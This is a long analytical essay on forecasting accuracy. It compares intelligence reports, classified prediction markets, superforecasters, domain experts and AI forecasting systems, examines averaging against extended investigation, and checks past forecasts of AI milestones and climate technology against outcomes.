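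They also rejected the idea that each report contained a true probability for readers to find. Someone who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, and officials can act only on what they understand from the report. On this view, being misread is one way a written report fails.

That is reasonable for deciding which document to give an official, but it means the trial can't distinguish between two possible problems. The analysts may have reasoned well but written vaguely, which they could fix by adding numbers. Or the investigation itself may have led them to the wrong view, which numbers wouldn't fix.

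Lehner and Stastny still thought the market's lead probably came from combining independent judgments. They did not explain why readers who worked alone had done just as well.

Mandel suggests a cleaner trial, in which analysts or small teams would answer the market's own questions by their usual methods. Some would give numbers, and others would choose from the seven phrases US intelligence has approved for expressing likelihood, such as "likely". Each phrase has a published numerical range, so nobody would have to guess what a report meant.

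### Consensus reports and professional traders

Several analysts from several agencies contributed to each report and agreed on its judgments, so the trial did not show a crowd beating a lone expert, as people sometimes claim. The reports were more like the work of an expert panel than like Cotra's report on AI timelines or Kokotajlo's essay. They may also have had a panel's weaknesses, such as vague wording that everyone could accept.

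The crowd was unusual as well, because all the traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They chose which questions to answer and when, and they soon learned how they had done. Analysts who write intelligence reports, by contrast, usually cover the subject a manager assigns, by a deadline. So the trial compares two ways of combining professional judgments under different working conditions. It offers almost no evidence about a crowd of amateurs, or about one analyst who spends a year on a question.

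### What readers got from the reports

The readers revised their own forecasts 190 times after finishing a report. They moved towards the report's conclusion in 153 cases, becoming more accurate in 72 and less accurate in 81. They moved away from the conclusion in the other 37 cases, and 32 of those revisions made their forecasts more accurate. One reader started at 60%, read the report as implying 75%, and then went down to 25%.

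Stastny and Lehner infer that the readers must have learned something from the reports besides the forecasts. The analysis of causes showed them what to look for, and they sometimes drew a better conclusion from it than the report writers had. The researchers therefore suggest using crowds to forecast what will happen and reports to understand why.

This fits with the fact that at most nine of the 37 revisions went against the reader's own interpretation of the report, updated for later events. For example, a reader might learn from a report that violence depends on a militia getting weapons, remember that the shipment never arrived, and lower the forecast.

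But the forecasts could also have improved because about four in five of the events never happened, so lowering a forecast for any reason usually made it more accurate. If all 37 revisions had been downward, we would expect about 30 improvements, close to the actual 32. The published figures don't show how many revisions were downward. To test properly whether the reports helped, researchers would need a second group of readers who reconsidered their forecasts without seeing a report.

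### The 30% claim

A more famous comparison, between superforecasters and intelligence analysts, became public on 1 November 2013. David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepted messages. He attributed this to an unnamed participant.

People usually support the claim with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It compared the classified market with several of the Good Judgment Project's methods on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he probably had another source.

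The study's result depends heavily on how the project combined its forecasts.

| Good Judgment Project method | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 34.7% more accurate (average score 0.15 against 0.23) |
| The project's own prediction market | Roughly level |
| Simple average of forecasters | Notably worse |

The best algorithm gave more weight to people with good track records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team chose it after seeing how all the methods scored, although several others came within 2% of it.

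Its pool was not a superforecaster team either. In the comments on the review by technicalities and Yagudin, someone who had checked the project's public data said that the pool held thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. The confusion is understandable, since members of the project had described the result in a 2017 paper as a win for superforecasters.

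The fairest comparison is between the two markets. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by two researchers from the consultancy Arb, puts the amateurs' advantage in that comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. An earlier account from the project, quoted by AI Impacts, also suggests that the two markets were close. In that account, the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market.

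A tie is still striking, because the amateurs had no secret information. Several things might explain why the analysts' secrets didn't give them a lead. One commenter on the review cites experiments in which people trusted information more simply because it was secret. The same commenter doubts that the classified market captured much expertise, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could bet on the rouble. The analysts might also have done much better if the amateurs' algorithm had been applied to their forecasts, but nobody seems to have tried this.

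The third row of the table shows that a plain average of many amateurs' forecasts was less accurate than the analysts' forecasts. The project overtook the analysts only by selecting and weighting forecasters and adjusting the combined forecast. A sponsor who takes the mean of a few dozen quick opinions should not expect the famous 30% advantage.

We also can't conclude from the two studies that amateurs beat intelligence reports. One found that amateurs beat the market and the other that the market beat the reports, but the studies used different questions, and the reports' poor score may partly reflect how people read them.

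Secret information can still be decisive. US intelligence was already calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, and later called it very high. According to IFP, forecasters on Metaculus didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle of Kyiv, they gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. This is one case, and people remember it because the agencies were right, but few outsiders could have made up for the missing intelligence by averaging forecasts.

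### Forecasters against experts

In their 2022 review for Arb, technicalities and Yagudin were 95% confident that the best forecasters beat simple statistical models. They were much less sure that forecasters beat experts, because they had found few studies. In the best of those studies, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

The review's 3% advantage for forecasters comes from 217 questions about infectious disease. IFP adds that people who were both health experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they were probably better at it than most of their colleagues. Forecasters' advantage over typical experts may therefore be larger. Even so, a few percent is a much weaker reason to bypass specialists than 30% would be.

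Newer studies mostly compare one kind of crowd with another. In the large competition that *Crowd Prediction Systems* analyses, prediction markets were statistically tied with polls of forecasters working in teams. This is evidence against the review's claim that polls generally do better than markets.

Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters with a large commercial market on decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.159 for the market, and they were ahead on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result. The 1,756 daily scores also amount to far fewer than 1,756 independent tests, because many of them concern the same meeting.

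In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the test's questions from prediction markets, for which each entrant received the market price. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it by more than chance would explain. The superforecasters' median was one of two entrants that came close. Copying a busy market's price is apparently hard to improve on.

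None of these newer comparisons includes a written report. For that, the best evidence outside the American trial comes from Canada.

### Analysts who wrote down their numbers

One division of Canada's strategic intelligence unit, responsible for the Middle East and Africa, required its analysts to attach a probability out of ten to their forecasts. These numbers appeared only in internal drafts, not in the finished reports that officials read. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. One example was a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

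The analysts did extremely well. In 94% of cases their forecast was on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. This score has three parts:

**Brier score = *V* − *D* + *C***

- *V* is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the share of events that happened. It is the score someone would get by stating that share every time.
- *D* is discrimination, the credit for giving higher probabilities to the events that happened.
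- *C* is the penalty for poor calibration.

The calibration table from the American trial allows a rough comparison, which counts each question once.

| | *V* | *D* | *C* | Brier score | *D* as a share of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports, as read | 0.149 | 0.023 | 0.097 | 0.22 | 15% |
| US classified market | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.14 | 35% |
| Canadian analysts | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 | 76% |

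The last column shows how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts explained. For the best experts in Tetlock's long study, Mandel and Barnes put it at about 20%.

The Canadian result makes it hard to believe that report-writing itself ruins forecasts. These forecasts also came from an organisation where managers reviewed each analyst's judgment and colleagues often commented. The most obvious difference from the American trial is that the analysts who wrote the Canadian reports supplied the numbers themselves.

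The Canadian forecasts were mainly too cautious. Events the analysts called likely happened even more often than forecast, and unlikely ones less often, particularly on the harder and more important questions. The extremizing formula described earlier, with *a* = 2.2, would have reduced their average calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose that value using the same forecasts, and they warn other agencies not to copy it. The same adjustment would have raised the American reports' forecasts of around 70%, although only a third of those events happened.

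The study left out about 16% of the forecasts because they were worded too vaguely to have a number, and about a fifth of those with numbers because their outcomes were unclear. Including the forecasts with unclear outcomes and giving them partial scores raises the average Brier score to 0.090. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% gives 0.097, which is still very good.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) raise a more serious objection in *Judging political judgment*. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, so the analysts must have found many of the questions easy. Experts did rate 55% of the questions as harder, but only after the outcomes were known, when surprises tend to look less surprising. The best teams in the IARPA tournament had similar scores over similar periods.

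Mandel and Barnes returned to this point in a later study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, this time converting the analysts' verbal probabilities into numbers. Calibration was again very good, and the analysts were as accurate on the reports' headline judgments as on the rest, so it is less likely that many trivial predictions explained the earlier score. But headline judgments can be easy too, and no one has put the Canadian questions to a crowd.

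### How close these questions come to unprecedented ones

Most of the American market's questions were open for between several months and a year, and 96% of the forecasts in the first Canadian study had a horizon of less than a year. They covered events like elections, alliances and militia clashes, which have a history, often in the same country. Mellers and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether a unique event can have a probability. One side argues that every event is unique in some respect and that it depends on the choice of reference class. By that standard, these events differ from unprecedented ones in degree, but the difference is large, because analysts can count earlier clashes between two militias but have no earlier cases of human extinction to count.

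A short deadline also makes "nothing will change" a strong answer, but that may be the wrong habit for an unprecedented event. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed World War III, should not expect public acclaim. Yet one such miss has little effect on an average score. Suppose the 99 questions included a surprise on the scale of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and one method gave it 2% while another gave it 60%. The miss would worsen the first method's average Brier score by about 0.008 relative to the second's, a tenth of the gap between the reports and the market.

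A quiet outcome doesn't prove that a question was easy, either. Their example is whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by some date. If the date passes peacefully, the forecaster who said 1% gets the best score, even though one nervous officer might have been enough to start a war.

The forecasters in these studies also had help that people forecasting unprecedented questions don't get. Traders on the classified market learned from their results, and Canadian analysts had to defend their judgments to managers who would soon see what happened. The traders still shared a bias towards expecting change, which was discovered only because the questions resolved.

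Imputed probabilities would be even less reliable on unprecedented questions. A reader who has to put a number on "we cannot rule out a clash" can at least consider how often such groups have fought. If a report said the same about a new kind of catastrophe, one careful reader might take it to mean 1% and another 30%, and there might never be an outcome to check those numbers against.

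## Does the gain come from more people or more work?

A crowd may outperform a report because it has more people, whose errors partly cancel, or because the report's extra work added little. The American intelligence trial can't separate these explanations, but five readers working alone did about as well as the whole market, which gives some reason to doubt that the number of people was decisive. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on ten analysts for a week each or one analyst for ten weeks.

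### More information for the same forecaster

*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces part of a 1973 talk in which the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers. The experts picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most want to know from a list of 88 about each horse's past performance. Slovic then gave them disguised data from 40 real races. They ranked the top five horses in each race four times, with more facts each time.

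On average, the eight experts were as accurate with five facts as with 40. Three got worse as they learned more, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2013) reports three further studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy, and suggests that people don't allow for their limited ability to use extra information.

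The handicappers' results are a good reason to distrust the confidence of someone who has read a great deal, but weaker evidence that deep reports are a waste of effort. The handicappers had already chosen their five best facts, so each later batch was bound to be less useful. They also couldn't look for anything that wasn't on the list, whereas an analyst with a year to work can decide what to look for next.

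Slovic also had the experts judge races a second time. Their rankings changed more between attempts when they had 40 facts than when they had five, so the extra information made their judgments noisier. If accuracy stayed the same despite the added noise, the extra facts probably improved the judgments in another way that offset it. Averaging the eight experts' rankings would have removed much of the noise and kept the improvement. Information that doesn't make a single forecaster more accurate may still help a group, although a study of eight people is only weak evidence for this.

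### Returning to a question

In the Good Judgment Project's data, the gain seems to come more from extra work than from extra people. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. People who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at how forecasters update in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from all four years of the tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to restate their first forecast or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters also looked at more information and improved over time. Those who made small changes were more accurate because their first forecasts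 were better and needed less correction.

These people chose how hard to work, so those who worked harder may have been better forecasters anyway. Updating also improves a score without any deeper analysis, because the tournament scored forecasts for every day a question was open. Suppose two people give 30% to an event that doesn't happen. One leaves the forecast alone and scores 0.09, where lower is better. The other reads a news story halfway through showing that the event has become unlikely, drops to 5%, and averages 0.046, about half the first person's score. Updating helps when news keeps arriving, and on many unprecedented questions very little does.

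### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why some forecasters in the same tournament did better, in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Their *BIN model* assumes that many small signals add up to a total, *Z\**, and that the event happens if the total is high enough. A forecaster's reading of the signals is *Z*. The model describes that reading with three quantities:

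- *Bias* is the average difference between *Z* and *Z\**, such as a general tendency to expect change.
- *Information* is the covariance between *Z* and *Z\**, meaning how much of the reading varies with the real signals.
- *Noise* is the rest of the variance in *Z*, which comes from reacting to things that have nothing to do with the outcome.

If someone gives the base rate every time, their forecasts contain no noise and no information. The researchers can separate noise from information because information makes forecasts higher for events that happen than for events that don't, while noise only spreads the forecasts out.

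If *Z\** has a variance of 1 and Ann has 0.4 units of information and 0.4 of noise, her reading has a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. Ben has the same information but only 0.1 of noise, so his correlation is 0.57. To match him by learning more, with her noise unchanged, Ann would need about 0.55 units of information, over a third more than she has. Alternatively, an organiser could average her reading with those of three people who have the same information and equally large but independent noise. This would cut the noise to 0.1 and match Ben's correlation without anyone learning more.

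Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that the tournament's training, teams and selection of top performers all worked largely by reducing noise. Noise reduction accounted for roughly half of the improvement, and lower bias and more information accounted for the rest. The result for training surprised them because its designers had intended it to correct psychological biases.

The result supports averaging, which reduces independent noise, but it doesn't show that more work is useless. The training took about an hour, and nobody in the tournament spent months on one question. The model explains differences between people who all worked fairly quickly on questions that newspapers covered.

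### Asking one person again

An analyst working alone could also try to reduce noise by estimating the same thing several times. How well this works depends on *f*, the share of the analyst's noise that is fresh each time. Repeating the estimate doesn't help if the analyst always relies on the same misremembered fact, because the error recurs.

Apart from the shared bias, the average of *k* estimates from one person has an expected squared error of σ²(1 − *f* + *f*/*k*), compared with σ²/*n* for the average of one estimate each from *n* independent people. A second estimate from the same person therefore reduces the error by *f*σ²/2, while an estimate from a second person reduces it by σ²/2. Even the average of unlimited estimates from one person is only as accurate as the average of one estimate each from 1/(1 − *f*) people.

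In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Averaging two guesses from the same person improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging guesses from two people when the second guess was immediate, and about a third as much when it came three weeks later.

| Situation | *f* | Unlimited guesses are worth |
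|---|---|---|
| Second guess made immediately | 0.1 | 1.1 people |
| Second guess three weeks later | 0.33 | 1.5 people |
| The guessing study described earlier | 0.5 | 2 people |

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, got more out of each person by telling them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again on that basis. This improved accuracy roughly half as much as adding a second person. So an analyst with months to work could usefully build a second model from different assumptions. Its errors would differ more from the first model's than a rerun's would, though a colleague would still help more.

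### Rerunning an AI forecaster

AI systems let researchers vary the number of forecasters and the amount of work separately, or nearly so. Researchers can run the same system ten times, with no memory of earlier runs, and set how much it searches or reasons each time. But because every run uses the same model, the runs are more like repeated guesses from one forgetful person than guesses from ten people.

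*AIA Forecaster* describes experiments of this kind on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The system could search the news before forecasting, either with a few queries fixed at the start or *agentically*, choosing each query based on what it had already found.

| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, ten runs averaged | 0.1230 |
| Agentic search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Fixed queries, ten runs averaged | 0.1174 |
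| Agentic search, ten runs averaged | 0.1140 |
| The same, plus a supervisor that searches again | 0.1125 |

Averaging ten runs improved the score by 0.0042. Ten independent runs should remove 90% of the noise, so the total noise was about 0.0047. A typical run therefore differed from the system's average by about seven percentage points. Even averaging infinitely many runs would have given a score of about 0.1135.

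Search mattered more, improving the score by 0.0090. A single run with agentic search did better than the average of ten runs without it, and adding more runs without search would hardly have helped. In a small live test on 64 prediction-market questions, where lower scores are better, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Answering 50% every time would have scored better than the system did without search.

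But a model that can't search has no information about events since its training, while even a quick human forecaster has seen the news. So the difference between fixed and agentic search is a fairer measure of extra work. That difference was 0.0034, slightly less than the gain from averaging ten runs.

Discussion helped this system only when it brought in new evidence, a result that is also relevant to expert panels. The supervisor read all ten forecasts, ran new searches to settle their disagreements, and changed the average only when it was highly confident. An earlier supervisor reasoned about the forecasts without searching and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers.

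In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from search. They wrote 330 questions from news stories of January to March 2026 and had the AI come up with its own possible answers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could search freely on the day before each question resolved, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, about twice as often as with a single query.

Longer reasoning helps too, up to a point. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort, and accuracy stopped rising after the second-highest level. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. The bots all answered the same questions, so the eight results are not independent.

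The way a system organises its work can matter as much as the amount. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 on 90 prediction-market questions. One let the model think and search freely, and the other made it break each question into factors and search for evidence on those factors. The structured version was more accurate at low, medium and high effort, with the widest lead at low effort. It also used fewer searches at medium and high effort.

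In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) had a system keep a running note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, this cut the typical spread between runs on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 and improved the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. These scores already came from averaging five runs, so less noise explains only a small part of the improvement. However, the system also saw the market price, and the notes may have helped by keeping its forecast from drifting away from a good estimate. The same notes did not help GPT-5.4.

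### When a long investigation gets stuck

More work can also make a forecaster stick to an early mistake. In their main experiment, Goel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 follow all 330 questions for three simulated months and revise its forecasts as news arrived. By the end it had used 12.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but its top answer was right only 24.8% of the time. When the same model started each question from scratch the day before the question resolved, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time.

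The fresh runs also handled one question at a time, which may explain some of the difference. But another test suggests the early forecasts were part of the problem. The researchers started five different models from the weakest model's forecasts and told them when those forecasts were scoring badly. None of the five improved enough to score better than making no forecast at all. Some models also treated their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

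People who have spent a year on a report may do the same, though they can hand the draft to a critic. A sponsor could guard against this cheaply by giving the collected evidence to someone who hasn't seen the conclusion and asking for a new forecast.

### Ten bots, 274 bots and ten professionals

Metaculus runs the most direct current comparison between people and AI, in which its professional forecasters and a set of bots answer the same questions before the outcome is known. It scores the teams by 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals'. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for the bots:

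| Season | Bots in the team | Score against ten professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Top 10 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | Top 10 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | Top 10 | −0.26 |
| Summer 2026 | All 274 | −12.08 |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

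The professionals still look stronger individually. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer. But the two teams perform almost equally well, so pooling seems to help the bots more. This is probably because the professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts over three days, so each of them already benefits from the group. The bots have 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' forecasts.

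But a larger pool isn't always better. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but teams got worse as they grew beyond ten. By summer, pooling every bot had turned a near tie into a clear loss. Going from ten bots to 274 can remove only the last tenth or so of their independent noise, and it adds much weaker forecasters who probably share mistakes. In spring, 65 of the bots came from Metaculus and used the same prompt.

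The organiser also has to keep the forecasts independent. When Goel and colleagues showed three copies of one model their pooled forecast, the copies' forecasts moved towards it, even though the scoring rewarded adding something different. They were about as accurate as forecasts from copies that worked alone.

The leading AI system in the ForecastBench tie mentioned earlier also combines several models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasts there date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with current AI. Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer at about the same time.

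### What the same money would buy

None of these forecasting studies compares one long run with many short ones at equal cost. Successful bots usually combine the two. In a Metaculus survey from autumn 2025, prize-winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with seven for the others. Their makers spread the calls over research, forecasting, criticism and averaging, so the survey can't show which of these justified its cost.

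In *Single-agent LLMs outperform multi-agent systems on multi-hop reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one AI agent the same total amount of thinking as a group of agents, and the single agent did better. But multi-hop reasoning means linking known facts to reach a definite answer, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Someone who stops halfway has no useful answer to average with others, whereas even a hasty forecast contains some information.

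The scores in *AIA Forecaster*, where lower is better, give a rough estimate of when more work per forecast beats more forecasts. If the budget covers ten runs with fixed queries, they score 0.1174. If an agentic run costs twice as much, the same budget buys five, and their average should score about 0.1145. At five times the cost it buys two, which should score 0.1159, still better than the ten fixed-query runs. At ten times the cost it buys only one, which scores 0.1182, slightly worse. On these estimates, the extra work is worth its cost as long as the sponsor can still afford more than one forecast.

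These differences are small for a sample of 498 questions, and the exact break-even point could easily be elsewhere. The general pattern should be more reliable, because most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few forecasts. A sponsor who can afford a single year-long report might do better with three or four shorter investigations by people who don't consult one another until they finish.

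It is harder to say how long each investigation should be when the question is unprecedented. Search improved the AI forecasts because the news contained relevant facts, and another hour of searching was likely to find some of them. On a question like whether AI will cause human extinction, the useful facts may not exist yet. Extra work could then improve the forecast only by correcting the reasoning, and none of these experiments measured how often it does that.

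## How crowds and panels forecast AI milestones

Forecasters have made numerical forecasts for many AI milestones that had no close precedent, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check whether the forecasters share a bias. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so any such bias should show up as median forecasts that repeatedly miss in the same direction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

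In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants made their last forecasts at the end of October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament is best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100, but many of its questions were about much earlier dates.

About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. (Accounts disagree on whether there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the other way round.) In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director describes four stages:

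1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants also explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, according to Karger. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophic risks and a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. The institute counts 172 questions, presumably because many asked about several dates.

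The design resembles the IDEA protocol but allowed much more time for discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. In comments on the announcement, some participants blame the format of the debate, which took place in written threads without calls. One recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

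### Thirty-eight outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Its companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the gap between the best and worst groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that it could be luck. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

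Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Even so, the medians did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a formula that predicted no change, which individual forecasters had failed to do. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened.

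The overall tie therefore comes largely from questions where events followed precedent, which AI progress did not. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
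| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not independent. The odds in favour of the experts would be about 65 to one if these were four independent yes-or-no events, but are nearer three to one if they amount to only one test.

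The experts may also have done better partly because of how the organisers recruited them. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement expect AI to advance quickly and dangerously, and people who already held that view would have done well on these four questions without knowing more about language models.

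Both groups still missed in the same direction, and extremizing their forecasts would have made the error much worse. The exponent of 2.5 used earlier would have cut the superforecasters' probability of Olympiad gold from 2.3% to less than 0.01% (about 1 in 12,000), yet AI reached that milestone within three years.

The same people expected too much from climate technology. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much (0.32 million) and the experts 60 times as much (0.60 million).

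Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, so they did not have a general bias against new technology. The superforecasters were closer than the other group on both climate questions and further off on all four AI questions. A simple explanation is that they expected less change whatever the subject, which helped them when progress was slower than forecast and hurt them when it was faster. That would also explain how the groups could tie overall.

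Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have fixed either error. Any weighted average of their hydrogen forecasts would fall between $3.50 and $4.50, and the right answer was well outside that range.

### One year ahead

A later survey had better results. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers where AI would stand at the end of the year. 421 people answered, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this crowd was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

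| Measure | Known at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Share of the actual rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
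| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly right, except for Cybench. This is a little generous, because it judged the OSWorld forecast against a final score of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Measured against the corrected score, the median missed about a quarter of the rise. Four of the five medians were too low, two of them only barely.

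Some of the people who underestimated Cybench scores hadn't extended the existing trend and relied on a feeling that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests attracts scrutiny. That argument was reasonable, but they gave it too much weight.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Epoch AI considers whether people had confused annualised revenue (the current month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with the total for the year. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two clearly used the yearly total, so confusion was probably not the main cause of the error.

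An out-of-date starting figure contributed more to the error. The survey's $4.7 billion included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and by December the companies' combined revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold revenue growth. Applying that growth to the newer figure would have given about $22 billion, removing roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, whereas many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

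The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI abolished a fourth rating, for persuasion, and the question about it never resolved.

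The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was a rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but the figure reached only about 0.6%. Although this crowd took fast AI progress for granted, its errors on AI-related questions did not all run in the same direction.

### Horizon, data or knowledge

AI Digest's readers came much closer on benchmarks than the tournament's participants because they were forecasting one year ahead, while the tournament's AI questions ran for two or three. Errors in a growth rate compound, as they did in Cotra's report. If people expect a quantity to double each year and it triples instead, their forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three.

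The readers also had better data. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. AI Digest added these scores to the survey some weeks after it opened. Anyone who answered with the o3 result in mind had to forecast a further rise of 17 points on FrontierMath rather than 39. The median forecast of 40% is still excellent by that measure, but much of the surprising rise had already happened.

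Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have since forecast too low even with a short horizon and recent data. In late 2025 the organisers asked them to predict the best score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for 2030.

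This test is small, however. A commenter points out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so a forecaster who combined their results would already have counted 20% of the test as solved.

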